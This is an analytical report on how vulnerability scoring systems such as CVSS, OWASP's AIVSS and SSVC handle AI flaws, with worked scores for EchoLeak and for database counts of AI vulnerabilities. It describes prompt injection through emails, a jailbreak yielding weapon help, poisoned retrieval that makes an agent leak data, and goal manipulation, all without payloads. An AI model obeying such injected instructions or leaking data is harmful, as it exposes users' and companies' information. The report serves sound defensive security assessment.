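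### A jailbreak that scores zero

Suppose a jailbreak makes a chatbot give detailed help with a biological weapon. The chatbot leaks no private data, nobody changes its files, and it keeps running. An analyst who follows the definitions closely would rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as "none". The CVSS score would then be zero, no matter how easy the jailbreak is to use.

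Another analyst could argue that the chatbot's safeguards are part of its integrity, because FIRST's definition of high integrity impact includes "a complete loss of protection". On that reading, a jailbreak that works over the network and needs no privileges or help from another user scores 7.5. The two analysts could agree on every fact about the jailbreak and still disagree about whether it is a serious vulnerability or not a vulnerability at all.

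The same problem affects insults, biased decisions and false medical advice. An analyst can describe any wrong output as a loss of integrity, but CVSS then can't distinguish advice that wastes someone's time from advice that kills them. Leaving out such harms would be reasonable if CVSS were just one of several scores people used. But in organisations that set deadlines by CVSS score, a jailbreak that scores 0.0 may never get a deadline.

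Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether existing scoring systems can tell attacks on language models apart. They scored 56 published attacks with several systems, including CVSS, and calculated each system's *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. The scores varied very little. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the systems' factors are poorly suited to these attacks, especially those that depend on context or offer only a fixed set of answers.

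CVSS would give little help to a team deciding which of the 56 attacks to deal with first, because their scores are so similar. The similar scores don't prove that the scoring system is bad, since equally dangerous attacks should get the same score. They also fit the email example, where the differences came from the assistant's tools, not the attack.

### Medical devices and industrial systems

Some of these faults have nothing to do with machine learning. Spring and colleagues mention complaints that CVSS doesn't apply properly to industrial control systems, medical devices and robots. SecurityWeek has also reported that CVSS scores are often misleading for industrial systems.

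A flaw that lets an attacker send false readings to an office thermometer can get the same base score as one that lets an attacker send a false dose to an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. Both score 7.5 if the attack works over a network, needs no privileges and completely destroys integrity, because the score doesn't reflect what the data are for. In a factory, a controller that stops for a minute may be much more dangerous than one that leaks its settings, but the formula weights a high loss of availability the same as a high loss of confidentiality unless the factory adjusts the weights.

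The trouble with cars and classifiers is therefore partly an older problem with computers that control physical things. Attacks on ordinary software can also be unreliable. An attack may depend on a *race condition*, in which two operations must happen in the right order, and getting the timing right can take many attempts. Precedents are harder to find for jailbreaks and transfer. A jailbreak can do harm through the information in an answer, even if every computer involved keeps working normally, and an attack can transfer between models that share no code.

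### What CVSS 4.0 changes

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists more attention to industrial systems and safety among the changes but doesn't mention AI. The specifications for versions 3.1 and 4.0 don't specifically explain how to score a model's learned behaviour, so an analyst has to reason by analogy with ordinary software.

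The new version splits attack complexity in two. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), attack complexity now covers only security measures an attacker must get past, and explicitly excludes the number of attempts. A new metric, *attack requirements*, covers other conditions the attacker doesn't fully control, such as race conditions, where the attacker may have to try several times.

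An analyst could use both the Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements metrics in CVSS 4.0 to score prompt injection. A classifier that blocks suspicious text would raise the attack complexity. If the model follows the injected instruction only some of the time, that would count as an attack requirement. This is clearer than version 3.1, but Attack Requirements has only two values, "none" and "present", so success rates of 5% and 0.05% would probably both count as "present".

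Version 4.0 also replaces scope with separate impact ratings for the *vulnerable system* and any *subsequent systems* that the attack affects. An analyst could record that the car's classifier lost integrity and that the car itself lost integrity and availability. A reader would then see which part of the score came from the car.

The analyst still has to decide where one system ends and the next begins. FIRST, for example, counts a database that serves only one smart speaker as part of the speaker. By the same reasoning, a classifier built for one car is part of the car, but one that anyone can download is a separate system. The analyst's answers still depend on the setting, but the vector now shows more of the analyst's assumptions.

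Another change in version 4.0 is useful for scoring the email assistant. Version 3.1 records only whether an attack needs a user's involvement. Version 4.0 also distinguishes *passive* interaction, such as opening a page that an attacker has altered, from *active* interaction, such as dismissing a security warning. Asking the assistant to summarize an inbox that contains a malicious message seems to be passive.

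For physical injury, there are two new safety metrics:

- A supplier can use a *supplemental* metric to report that an attack could cause at least a major injury to one person. It has no effect on the score.
- A customer can record the same danger in the environmental metrics, which can raise the score.

The NVD provides neither, so a published base score for the flawed classifier still wouldn't account for injuries to the car's passengers. But a carmaker that does its own assessment no longer has to describe an injury as a loss of availability. The safety metrics are less useful for jailbreaks, because FIRST requires that the attack could "predictably" injure someone, and it is hard to predict whether a person who gets instructions for a weapon will build it.

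CVSS version 4.0 replaces the version 3.1 formula with a lookup table. To build it, FIRST divided about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups of similar severity and asked experts to compare them. The table gives the highest score in each group, and a calculation lowers that score for less severe vectors in the group. This should make the scores agree better with expert opinion, but it can't add information that the metrics don't capture.

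Version 4.0 is worse for model flaws in one respect, because FIRST removed the metric that recorded whether a fix was available. That metric had little effect on the score, but it gave analysts a standard place to state that no fix existed. A new supplemental metric describes how much work customers must do to respond, which is useful but doesn't show whether a fix exists. Customers may be able to add a filter easily even if nobody knows how to repair the model behind it.

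### Scoring the whole attack

One reply to these criticisms is that analysts should score applications instead of models. If a stranger's message makes an email assistant send out private mail, the attacker has worked over a network, needed no account, and caused a loss of confidentiality. CVSS has a metric for each of these, and the score depends little on whether the cause was a missing check in the code or the model's tendency to follow instructions.

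Nagaraja and Bahsi extend this reply to attacks with several steps. They accept the finding by Mansour Bahar and Wazan that CVSS barely distinguishes individual attacks on language models, but argue that it can distinguish complete routes through a system. In their study of a hospital assistant, they calculated a score for each route as follows:

1. Give every step an exploitability score, using the CVSS 3.1 formula and a published vulnerability that resembles the step.
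2. Where an attacker can choose between several steps, use the highest score, because the attacker will take the easiest.
3. Where the attacker has to complete all the steps, use the lowest score, because the hardest step limits the attack.
4. Add the impact once, at the end, according to what the attacker achieves.

In a simplified example, an attacker has to get into the system and then inject a prompt. The two ways in have exploitability scores of 2.8 and 1.6, where a higher score means an easier step. The injection scores 2.1, so it is harder than the easier way in and limits the whole route to 2.1. A total loss of confidentiality adds 3.6, for a final score of 5.7.

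The method also shows how a defence changes the score. If a person has to approve the assistant's action, the attack requires user interaction, which lowers the exploitability of that step. The whole route becomes harder only if that step is now the hardest. A hospital could use this to avoid paying for a control that attackers can easily bypass.

But the third rule treats two difficult steps as no harder than one. If each step works half the time and the two are independent, the attacker completes both a quarter of the time. The method also keeps the two-answer scale for complexity, so a filter that stops 90% of attacks could have the same effect on the score as one that stops 99.99%. When no published vulnerability resembles a new attack on a language model, Nagaraja and Bahsi reuse the answers from one with similar requirements and explain their choice. That is sensible early in a design,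 but two teams could choose different vulnerabilities and get different scores.

This reply works for data leaks and other harms that CVSS was designed to measure. It doesn't help with the biological-weapon jailbreak, which would score zero even if the analyst described the whole application perfectly. It also gives the model's maker no single score that applies to every customer. That may be the right result, since the email assistant's score depended so much on its tools.

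### EchoLeak's two scores

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An attacker could exploit it by sending an email with carefully worded instructions. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that the attacker could obtain chat histories, documents and files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service.

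Microsoft and the NVD both scored it with CVSS 3.1. Their answers appear in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025):

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Scope | **Changed** | **Unchanged** |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | **Low** | **None** |
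| Availability | None | None |
| Exploitability | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Base score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

Under the CVSS formula, if the NVD had matched only Microsoft's answer for integrity, its score would have risen from 7.5 to 8.2. Matching only the answer for scope would have raised it to 8.6, and matching both would have given Microsoft's score of 9.3.

The records don't explain either choice, but both are defensible. Microsoft may have placed Copilot and the stored documents under separate security authorities, so that a flaw in one exposed data belonging to the other. The NVD's analyst may have reasoned that Copilot reads documents with the user's own permissions, so a single authority covered both. The attacker's instructions changed what Copilot did, which could count as a small loss of integrity. But the public description mentions only the disclosure of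 information, and an analyst who relied on it would have had little reason to record any other impact.

The Scope metric caused problems long before anyone scored a language model. The security company Sysdig describes it as one of the most complicated and least understood metrics, and says it led different vendors to score inconsistently. Version 4.0 would at least have required Microsoft and the NVD to rate the effects on Copilot separately from those on other systems. But *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, listed the version 4.0 score as awaiting analysis, and GCVE's record, updated in November 2026, still has only version 3.1 scores.

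Disagreement on two of eight metrics is also fairly normal. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) compares NIST's metric values with GitHub's for 40 vulnerabilities. The two agreed on 262 of 320 values (81.9%), an average of about one and a half disagreements per vulnerability. EchoLeak is only one case, but it gives little reason to think CVSS is much less consistent for a data leak through an AI application than for an ordinary bug.

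EchoLeak therefore supports the argument that CVSS can score prompt injection when an application releases data. Microsoft and the NVD agreed on how the attack worked, and both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. But neither score shows how often the attack succeeded, whether it would work on other companies' assistants, or whether Microsoft changed the model or only the software around it.

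The difference between 9.3 and 7.5 had little practical effect on Copilot's customers because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, leaving them nothing to install. Microsoft published the identifier on 11 June, and the NVD added its lower score on 10 July, according to the change history in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Command Injection Vulnerability* (2025). If customers had run the assistant on their own computers, a company with a shorter deadline for critical vulnerabilities might have had more or less time to fix the flaw depending on whose score it used.

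## Scoring systems designed for AI

CVSS describes AI applications with metrics written for ordinary software. Several newer systems have metrics for the AI itself. One of the most detailed is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, the foundation that ranks the risks of language-model applications. AIVSS starts with a CVSS score and raises that score according to how much an agent can do by itself.

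Version 0.8 of the OWASP AIVSS scoring system dates from March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). It covers only agents, so a classifier that misreads road signs is outside its scope.

### How AIVSS calculates a score

The assessor first works out a CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP rules out version 3.1 scores because the two versions measure impact differently. The assessor then rates ten properties of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full), and adds the ratings to get a factor sum between 0 and 10. Two formulas do the rest:

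Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

OWASP calls the uplift the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS). It is a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so the agent's properties can raise the score but never lower it. OWASP reasons that an agent makes an ordinary flaw more dangerous. An SQL injection in a passive reporting tool exposes data, but an agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

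The *threat multiplier* is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The *mitigation factor* is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial defences, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. The threat multiplier defaults to 0.97 and the mitigation factor to 1.00. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS.

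### One vulnerability, step by step

In one of OWASP's examples, a company's AI agent for public relations looks up background material in an internal database. A disgruntled employee plants false material there, and the agent starts leaking company data. The CVSS 4.0 score is only 5.8, because the attacker needs inside access, high privileges and considerable skill. The table shows how OWASP rated the agent.

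| Factor | What earns a full 1.0 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without a person's approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services | 0.5 |
| Language | Natural-language prompts directly drive planning and tool use | 1.0 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | Output varies a lot, with weak safeguards | 0.5 |
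| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1.0 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory lasts from one session to the next | 1.0 |
| Identity | Can switch roles or cross between customers' accounts | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1.0 |

The ratings add up to 7.5, and the score follows in three steps:

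1. Gap = 10 − 5.8 = 4.2
2. Uplift = 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06
3. AIVSS = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1.00 = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9 (high)

If the company gives the agent more powerful tools, so that its rating for tools rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the factor sum becomes 8.0, the uplift 3.26 and the score 9.1, which is rated critical.

The rating for self-modification shows how much the score depends on the assessor. OWASP gave it a full 1.0 on the grounds that the agent changes its own knowledge by looking things up. But the employee changed the database, and the agent only read it. An assessor who followed the definition in the table closely would probably choose 0, which would lower the score to 8.4. In version 0.5, OWASP chose 0 for the same scenario.

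Defences make a bigger difference. With the original ratings, partial mitigation reduces the score to 7.4 and strong mitigation to 5.9.

### What the CVSS baseline brings with it

AIVSS builds on a CVSS score, so assessors must still choose CVSS metrics for a model flaw, which can be hard. Many public records don't include a score that AIVSS can use. EchoLeak, for example, would need a new one.

OWASP prefers CVSS 4.0 partly because it has separate metrics for damage to other systems, and a compromised agent can often reach many of them. This is a good reason, but AIVSS can then count the same fact twice. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the CVSS score is 9.4 partly because the agent has connections to internal development tools. The same connections also give the agent full ratings for tools and for multi-agent interaction.

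The formula also behaves oddly when the CVSS score is low. Let *g* be the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Without mitigation, the two formulas combine into

AIVSS = (1 − *g*) × CVSS + 10*g*

This is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. For the public-relations agent, *g* is about 0.73, so any flaw with the same ratings scores at least 7.3, even if its CVSS score is zero. A jailbreak that harms no computer can score zero in CVSS, and AIVSS would give it a higher score. But that score would be the same whether the jailbreak produced a rude poem or instructions for a weapon, because the formula doesn't measure the harm done by the text.

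OWASP designed AIVSS so that a flaw with a low CVSS score can still receive a high AIVSS score. In another of its examples, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goals until its answers become unreliable, which scores 2.1 on CVSS and 7.1 on AIVSS. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. This advice is sensible and matches the controls that work best against prompt injection, but a team could reach the same conclusion from the ten ratings without calculating a score.

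### Arithmetic on ratings

The ratings "none", "partial" and "full" are *ordinal*, meaning they have an order but no defined distance between them. AIVSS still treats a partial rating as exactly half of a full one, and adds all ten factors as if they mattered equally.

Suppose one agent has full autonomy and powerful tools but rates 0 on everything else. Another has no tools and can't act without approval, but takes instructions in natural language, has a long memory, gives variable answers and is hard to audit. If each has a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, the first scores 6.0 and the second 6.9. Most security teams would worry more about the first. Tools are also much more dangerous when an agent can use them without approval, and a simple sum can't account for that.

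OWASP raises this problem, though mainly about the final scores. It warns that a step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9.0 to 10.0, so assessors should not average scores and should treat two scores in the same band as equal. This stops people from reading too much into a decimal, but it makes the edges of the bands more important. The public-relations agent's scores of 8.9 and 9.1 count as different even though they are closer together than 9.1 and 9.9, which count as the same. A half-point disagreement about the agent's tools could therefore change how quickly a company responds.

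The bands may also do little to distinguish flaws. Seven of OWASP's ten examples are critical and three are high, so a team that sorted them by band would have seven first priorities. On CVSS alone, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks and assumed no effective defences, so real assessments should vary more.

### Where the weights come from

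The history of AIVSS shows how much its scores depend on design choices. In version 0.5, the factor sum was itself the agentic risk score, and OWASP averaged it with the CVSS score before applying the threat multiplier. Two of the ten examples changed a great deal in version 0.8, although their CVSS scores stayed the same:

| Example | CVSS | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious code library takes over the agent's computer | 9.3 | 5.0 (medium) | 9.7 (critical) |
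| An attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals | 2.1 | 3.0 (low) | 7.1 (high) |

In the first example, OWASP also raised the factor sum from 1.0 to 6.5, but the new formula accounts for most of the difference. It would have given 9.4 with the old ratings.

OWASP defended the old average as a deliberate choice to weight the technical flaw and the agent equally. It preferred a transparent formula to complicated weights, and chose a three-point scale to help assessors agree. It also argued that the average "correctly moderates" the malicious library's high CVSS score. The new formula handles that example better, because an attacker who has taken over a computer is dangerous whether or not an agent runs on it. OWASP gave plausible reasons for both formulas, but derived neither from data on attacks.

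OWASP describes the mitigation factor's lower limit of 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. It sets a limit because agents can behave in ways that even validated defences don't cover. A limit is reasonable for a filter, but less so for a control that removes the agent's ability to do the damage. An agent with no forwarding function can't forward mail, yet strong mitigation still reduces the score by only a third.

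OWASP also surveyed its contributors in December 2025, but the results are weak support for the AIVSS weights. OWASP describes them as an external validation signal, although the respondents were helping to write AIVSS. Their ranking also differs from the scores. They placed manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe risks, but it has the lowest score of the ten examples. Cascading failures, in which one agent's errors spread to others, ranked near the bottom of the survey but score 9.4. Some of the difference may be because the survey asked about whole categories, while each score describes one scenario.

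### Alternatives to AIVSS

In 2020, Spring and colleagues suggested using Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a decision tree, for machine learning. Microsoft publishes a table of severity ratings for flaws in AI systems. Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods, including CORTEX, by Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), FRAME, from Ben-Gurion University, and a method by Nagaraja and Bahsi that applies CVSS to complete routes through a system.

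| System | Inputs | Output | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | A CVSS 4.0 score, ten ratings of the agent, exploit maturity, defences | A score from 0 to 10 | Security teams that assess agents |
| SSVC | Answers to a few questions about exploitation and harm | An action, such as "act" | Suppliers, operators and coordinators, with a tree for each |
| Microsoft's classification | The type of flaw and what an attacker gains | One of four severity levels | Microsoft's security response staff and people who report flaws to them |
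| CORTEX | Likelihood, impact and five kinds of modifier | A composite risk score | Auditors, risk managers and compliance staff |
| FRAME | A description of the system, and data on published attacks | A ranking of attacks by risk | System owners without expertise in attacks on models |
| Attack trees with CVSS | A map of attack steps and a score for each | A score for each route | Designers deciding where to put defences |

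**SSVC** does no arithmetic. In the version published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the analyst answers four questions:

- Are attackers exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a working attack?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the software or its information?
- How badly would an attack affect the organisation's mission and the public's well-being?

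The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the usual schedule, "Track\*" means the same with closer monitoring, "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

Suppose researchers publish an attack that makes the email assistant hand over a user's entire mailbox, and an attacker could automate it. The outcome is "Track" for a sports club where little depends on the assistant, and "Attend" for a hospital where a leak could seriously harm patients. If attackers start using the method, the hospital's outcome becomes "Act". The same change could raise an AIVSS score by at most 0.3, because the threat multiplier rises only from 0.97 to 1.00.

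SSVC also considers harm to people, so an analyst could give a weapons jailbreak a serious rating even if it damages no computer. But its outcomes are meant for flaws that someone can fix. For a model flaw with no complete fix, "Act" has to mean something else, such as removing a tool or switching the assistant off. SSVC's question about automation also doesn't distinguish an attack that works half the time from one that works one time in a thousand. OWASP is drafting a version of SSVC for agents and wants people to use it with AIVSS.

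**Microsoft's classification** works more like a reference table. It groups flaws into manipulation of a model's individual answers (including prompt injection), manipulation of the model itself (such as poisoning) and disclosure of information about the model or its training data. The severity of a manipulated answer depends on how the product uses it. This is the right emphasis, as the email assistant's CVSS scores showed. But Microsoft designed the table for its own products and handles harmful content separately, so it is little help with jailbreaks.

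**CORTEX** covers a much wider range of failures. Muhammad and colleagues sorted more than 1,200 incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. CORTEX multiplies the likelihood of a failure by its impact, with extra weight for severe outcomes. It then adjusts the result for the setting, the relevant regulations, technical exposure, conditions of use and the risk that remains after defences. Finally, it repeats the calculation many times with slightly different inputs (*Monte Carlo simulation*) to show how much the score could vary.

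A range is better than a single number, because a model's behaviour can change after retraining or with new data. But the simulation reflects only the uncertainty that somebody puts into it, so if the estimated likelihood is ten times too low, a thousand repetitions won't reveal the mistake. Many of the incidents come from the AI Incident Database and weren't security breaches, so they are a poor guide to how often attackers succeed. The modifier for regulations also mixes priority with likelihood, since a company's legal duty to deal with a flaw first doesn't make an attack more likely.

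FRAME instead starts from published research on attacks against models. It uses a language model to adapt the assessment to a particular system, and estimates how feasible each attack would be against it. This could help a hospital that has no specialist in evasion or poisoning. But researchers publish the attacks they find interesting, and real attackers may prefer cruder ones, as they did against the phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

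### Whether two assessors reach the same score

One study, *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), has tested this for AIVSS. The researchers identified 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI shopping agents make payments for users, and one person scored them all with version 0.5 of AIVSS. Eight other people from universities and industry then rated a sample of 25 threats. All eight rated the same five threats, and each also rated ten of the other 20, for a total of 120 ratings. The eight raters filled in the CVSS metrics and the ten factors, and the researchers calculated the scores.

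The severity band matched the original assessor's in 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5%). The researchers also calculated two statistics that allow for agreement by chance and give partial credit for choosing a neighbouring band. In both, 1 means perfect agreement:

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of assessors who chose the same band | 92.3% | 84.6% to 98.0% |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
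| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |

The statistics differ partly because they correct for chance agreement differently. When most threats fall in the same band, assessors will often agree even if their ratings carry little information. Alpha corrects for this more heavily than AC2 does. Its wide interval is also consistent with fairly modest agreement.

These results are encouraging, but they come from using AIVSS under favourable conditions. Aviv and colleagues gave the assessors two practice examples, told them which system design to assume, and added rules for the factors that are easiest to misread. For instance, assessors could count self-modification only if the agent could alter its own code, instructions, settings or policy while running. That rule would probably have excluded OWASP's rating for the public-relations agent. Two companies working only from OWASP's document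 might agree less often.

The study also measured agreement on severity bands, and assessors can disagree about several factors but still choose the same band. It did not test the current formula. In one of the study's examples, an attacker reuses a payment authorisation. With one agent, the CVSS score is 8.9 and the factor sum is 4.0. If several agents can reuse the authorisation at once, the rating for multi-agent interaction rises from 0 to 1. Under version 0.5, this raises the score from 6.3 to 6.7, both medium. With the same CVSS score and factor sums, version 0.8 would give 9.3 and 9.4, both critical. Assessors might agree just as often with the new formula, but this would need to be tested.

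*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a smaller study of a different method, in which two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating to 60.0% of the controls and were within one level on 96.7%. Most disagreements arose when a project's documents described a control but nothing showed that anyone enforced it. For example, one assessor might give credit for a promise to scan for vulnerabilities, while the other would want to see an automatic check that blocked unsafe code.

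Scorers using AIVSS must make a similar judgement when they choose between partial and strong mitigation. For the public-relations agent, that choice determines whether the score is 7.4 (high) or 5.9 (medium).

The FRAME paper compares the framework's results with experts' judgements on six real applications and reports close agreement. This supports the framework's rankings, but it doesn't show that two system owners would describe the same system in the same way. There appears to be no published study of agreement for Microsoft's classification or CORTEX.

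### Whether scores predict attacks

No published test seems to show that threats given high scores by any of these AI scoring systems are more likely to be used in real attacks. OWASP offers no such test for AIVSS. Aviv and colleagues showed that their eight high-rated threats were possible in a test system, but did not show that criminals would choose them.

A severity score doesn't have to predict attacks, since a flaw that would be catastrophic may deserve attention even if nobody has exploited it. But OWASP introduced the threat multiplier to make the score reflect how likely exploitation was at the time, and the multiplier now barely distinguishes a published exploit from active attacks. OWASP's reason is that attackers can use a published prompt injection immediately, without compiling or adapting any code. This explains why exploitation could quickly follow publication, but doesn't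 show that it usually does. Public records contain few successful prompt injection attacks.

Evidence from ordinary software also suggests that severity and exploitation need separate measures. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared how CVSS, SSVC, Microsoft's Exploitability Index and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) scored the same vulnerabilities. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. The study sorted the scores into levels and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between CVSS and each of the other systems was between −0.01 and 0.01.

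Some disagreement between CVSS and EPSS is natural because they measure different things. But a team that fixed the vulnerabilities with the highest CVSS scores first would work through a very different list from one that followed EPSS. AIVSS builds on CVSS, so it would need its own evidence of predictive accuracy before anyone used it to forecast attacks. EPSS can't forecast attacks on most model flaws because it covers only vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers.

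A direct test would be to score AI flaws when they become public and check a year later which ones attackers had exploited. The sample would need to be large, because if attackers exploited 1% of 200 flaws, there would be only two cases to learn from. Organisations can prepare for such a test by keeping the individual ratings as well as the final score. OWASP's standard report format already has a field for each of the ten factors, so researchers could later use old assessments to find out which factors predicted exploitation and replace the equal weights with better ones.

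## What the vulnerability databases record about AI

A researcher testing whether high-scoring AI flaws attract more attacks needs a list of the flaws and a list of those that attackers have exploited. Public databases are poor sources for both. Counts of AI vulnerabilities for 2025 range from 13 to 2,130, depending on the definition of AI, and the recorded exploits mostly involve ordinary bugs in the software around models. Database maintainers are also struggling with a very large number of reports, many produced with AI tools, about software of every kind.

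### One record in 64

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and found that roughly 2,000 (1.57%) concerned AI. About two thirds of these (1.05% of all records) were conventional flaws in the AI supply chain, such as bugs in frameworks. The other third (about 670, or 0.52% of all records) involved the attacks on models that NIST's taxonomy covers, such as prompt injection and poisoning. Suppliers and researchers have disclosed more vulnerabilities to these attacks since 2024, but some of the taxonomy's categories barely appear in the records.

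Maugeri used a group of AI agents to classify the 128,000 records because there were too many to read by hand. The agents worked in an *actor-critic* arrangement, in which one proposes a category and another looks for mistakes. Attacks on models are so rare in the records that even an accurate classifier can badly miscount them. If it wrongly labelled one in 400 of the other records as attacks on models, it would add about 320 false cases, nearly half of the 670 reported.

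It could also miss real cases, because many CVE descriptions are short and leave out the model's part in the attack. Maugeri recommends that future studies include the full advisories and related weakness entries. Some flaws also fit two categories. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* lists CVE-2025-53773, a prompt injection in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that lets an attacker run commands. This could count as an attack on a model or as a conventional flaw in a product that uses one, and a classifier's answer may depend on which part of the attack the description emphasizes.

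People have the same difficulty. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's database of security advisories for terms such as "llm" and "openai", and found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. They looked up the affected packages and found that 35 of the advisories (12%) concerned software unrelated to language models. The advisories have fields for the package, version, severity and weakness type, but none for whether a language model is involved.

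Two of the researchers then read 100 of the relevant advisories and assigned OWASP's risk categories. They found prompt injection in 18, excessive agency (a model with too much power to act) in 20 and supply-chain risks in 44, with some advisories in several categories. But the official weakness types were familiar ones, mainly code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization, so a count by weakness type would not show that a model was involved. For example, the advisory for a package called spacy-llm is correctly labeled "code injection", but an attacker reaches the faulty code through prompt templates and model-generated text.

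### From 13 to 2,130

The widest count comes from the security company Trend Micro. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues filtered CVE records by keyword, had a language model check the matches, and counted 2,130 AI vulnerabilities in 2025, or 4.42% of all CVE records that year. The narrowest count, Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025), left out secondary products such as website plug-ins with AI features and found only 13 in the part of 2025 it covered. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) started from a list of projects instead of a list of vulnerabilities.

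| Source | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | Flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations | Part of 2025 | 13 |
| Shifat and colleagues | GitHub advisories that mention language-model terms | January 2025 to January 2026 | 295 |
| *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* | Vulnerabilities in 77 projects for building and running language models | Not limited to one year | 529 |
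| Maugeri | Supply-chain flaws and attacks on models | 2021 to 2025 | About 2,000 |
| Girnus and colleagues | Eight categories, including graphics chips and their drivers | 2025 | 2,130 |

Most of the gap between the two largest studies may come from flaws in software for graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs train and run most large models, so Girnus and colleagues count flaws in NVIDIA's drivers and GPU libraries as AI vulnerabilities. These make up 3,127 of the 6,086 they found from 2018 to 2025. Without them, 2,959 remain, or about 1.3% of all CVE records from those years, which is close to Maugeri's 1.57%. A driver flaw can matter to a company that trains models, but the same driver may also be used for video games.

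Fluency Security's total looks too low even for prompt injection alone, since Shifat and colleagues found 18 cases in a sample of 100 GitHub advisories. But their sample covered a longer period, and not every GitHub advisory has a CVE identifier.

The counts also depend on who is looking for vulnerabilities. Girnus and colleagues found 194 AI vulnerabilities in 2020 and 539 in 2021, and attribute the increase to Google's audit of its own TensorFlow framework. Recorded vulnerabilities in servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, also rose from none in 2024 to 95 in 2025, as this new kind of software attracted both users and researchers. Girnus and colleagues take the shift from hardware towards applications as a sign that attackers are following AI into everyday use, but a count of disclosures mostly measures what researchers and suppliers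 have found.

Ordinary bugs dominate in all the large counts. In the data from Girnus and colleagues, the most common weakness was cross-site scripting, an old website flaw. The counts are good evidence about AI software but weak evidence about models. If CNAs follow NVIDIA's advice to assign CVE identifiers to applications and frameworks instead of models, the databases will contain few model flaws, however many exist.

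### Discussions without identifiers

Nguyen and colleagues looked for security problems where developers first mention them, collecting more than two million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects. The classifier they trained to pick out discussions about security found far more than a search for words such as "vulnerability" did. The final collection had 312,868 discussions, and only 320 of them, about one in a thousand, had a link to a CVE identifier.

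The 99.9% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of AI vulnerabilities that have no identifier. Nguyen and colleagues read a sample of the discussions the classifier had selected and found that about 13% were not about security. Their definition of a security issue also includes accidents that make a system unavailable, such as a program crashing on an unfamiliar file type or an outage at a company whose service the program uses. Neither would normally get a CVE identifier. One flaw can also produce many discussions. After attackers put a hidden cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition, users of several other projects reported the problem separately.

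Nobody has measured what proportion of the discussions describe a distinct flaw that qualifies for an identifier. If it were one in 100, there would be about 3,100 such flaws, and the 320 linked discussions would suggest that at most a tenth of them had an identifier. That gap would still be large, but far smaller than a thousandfold.

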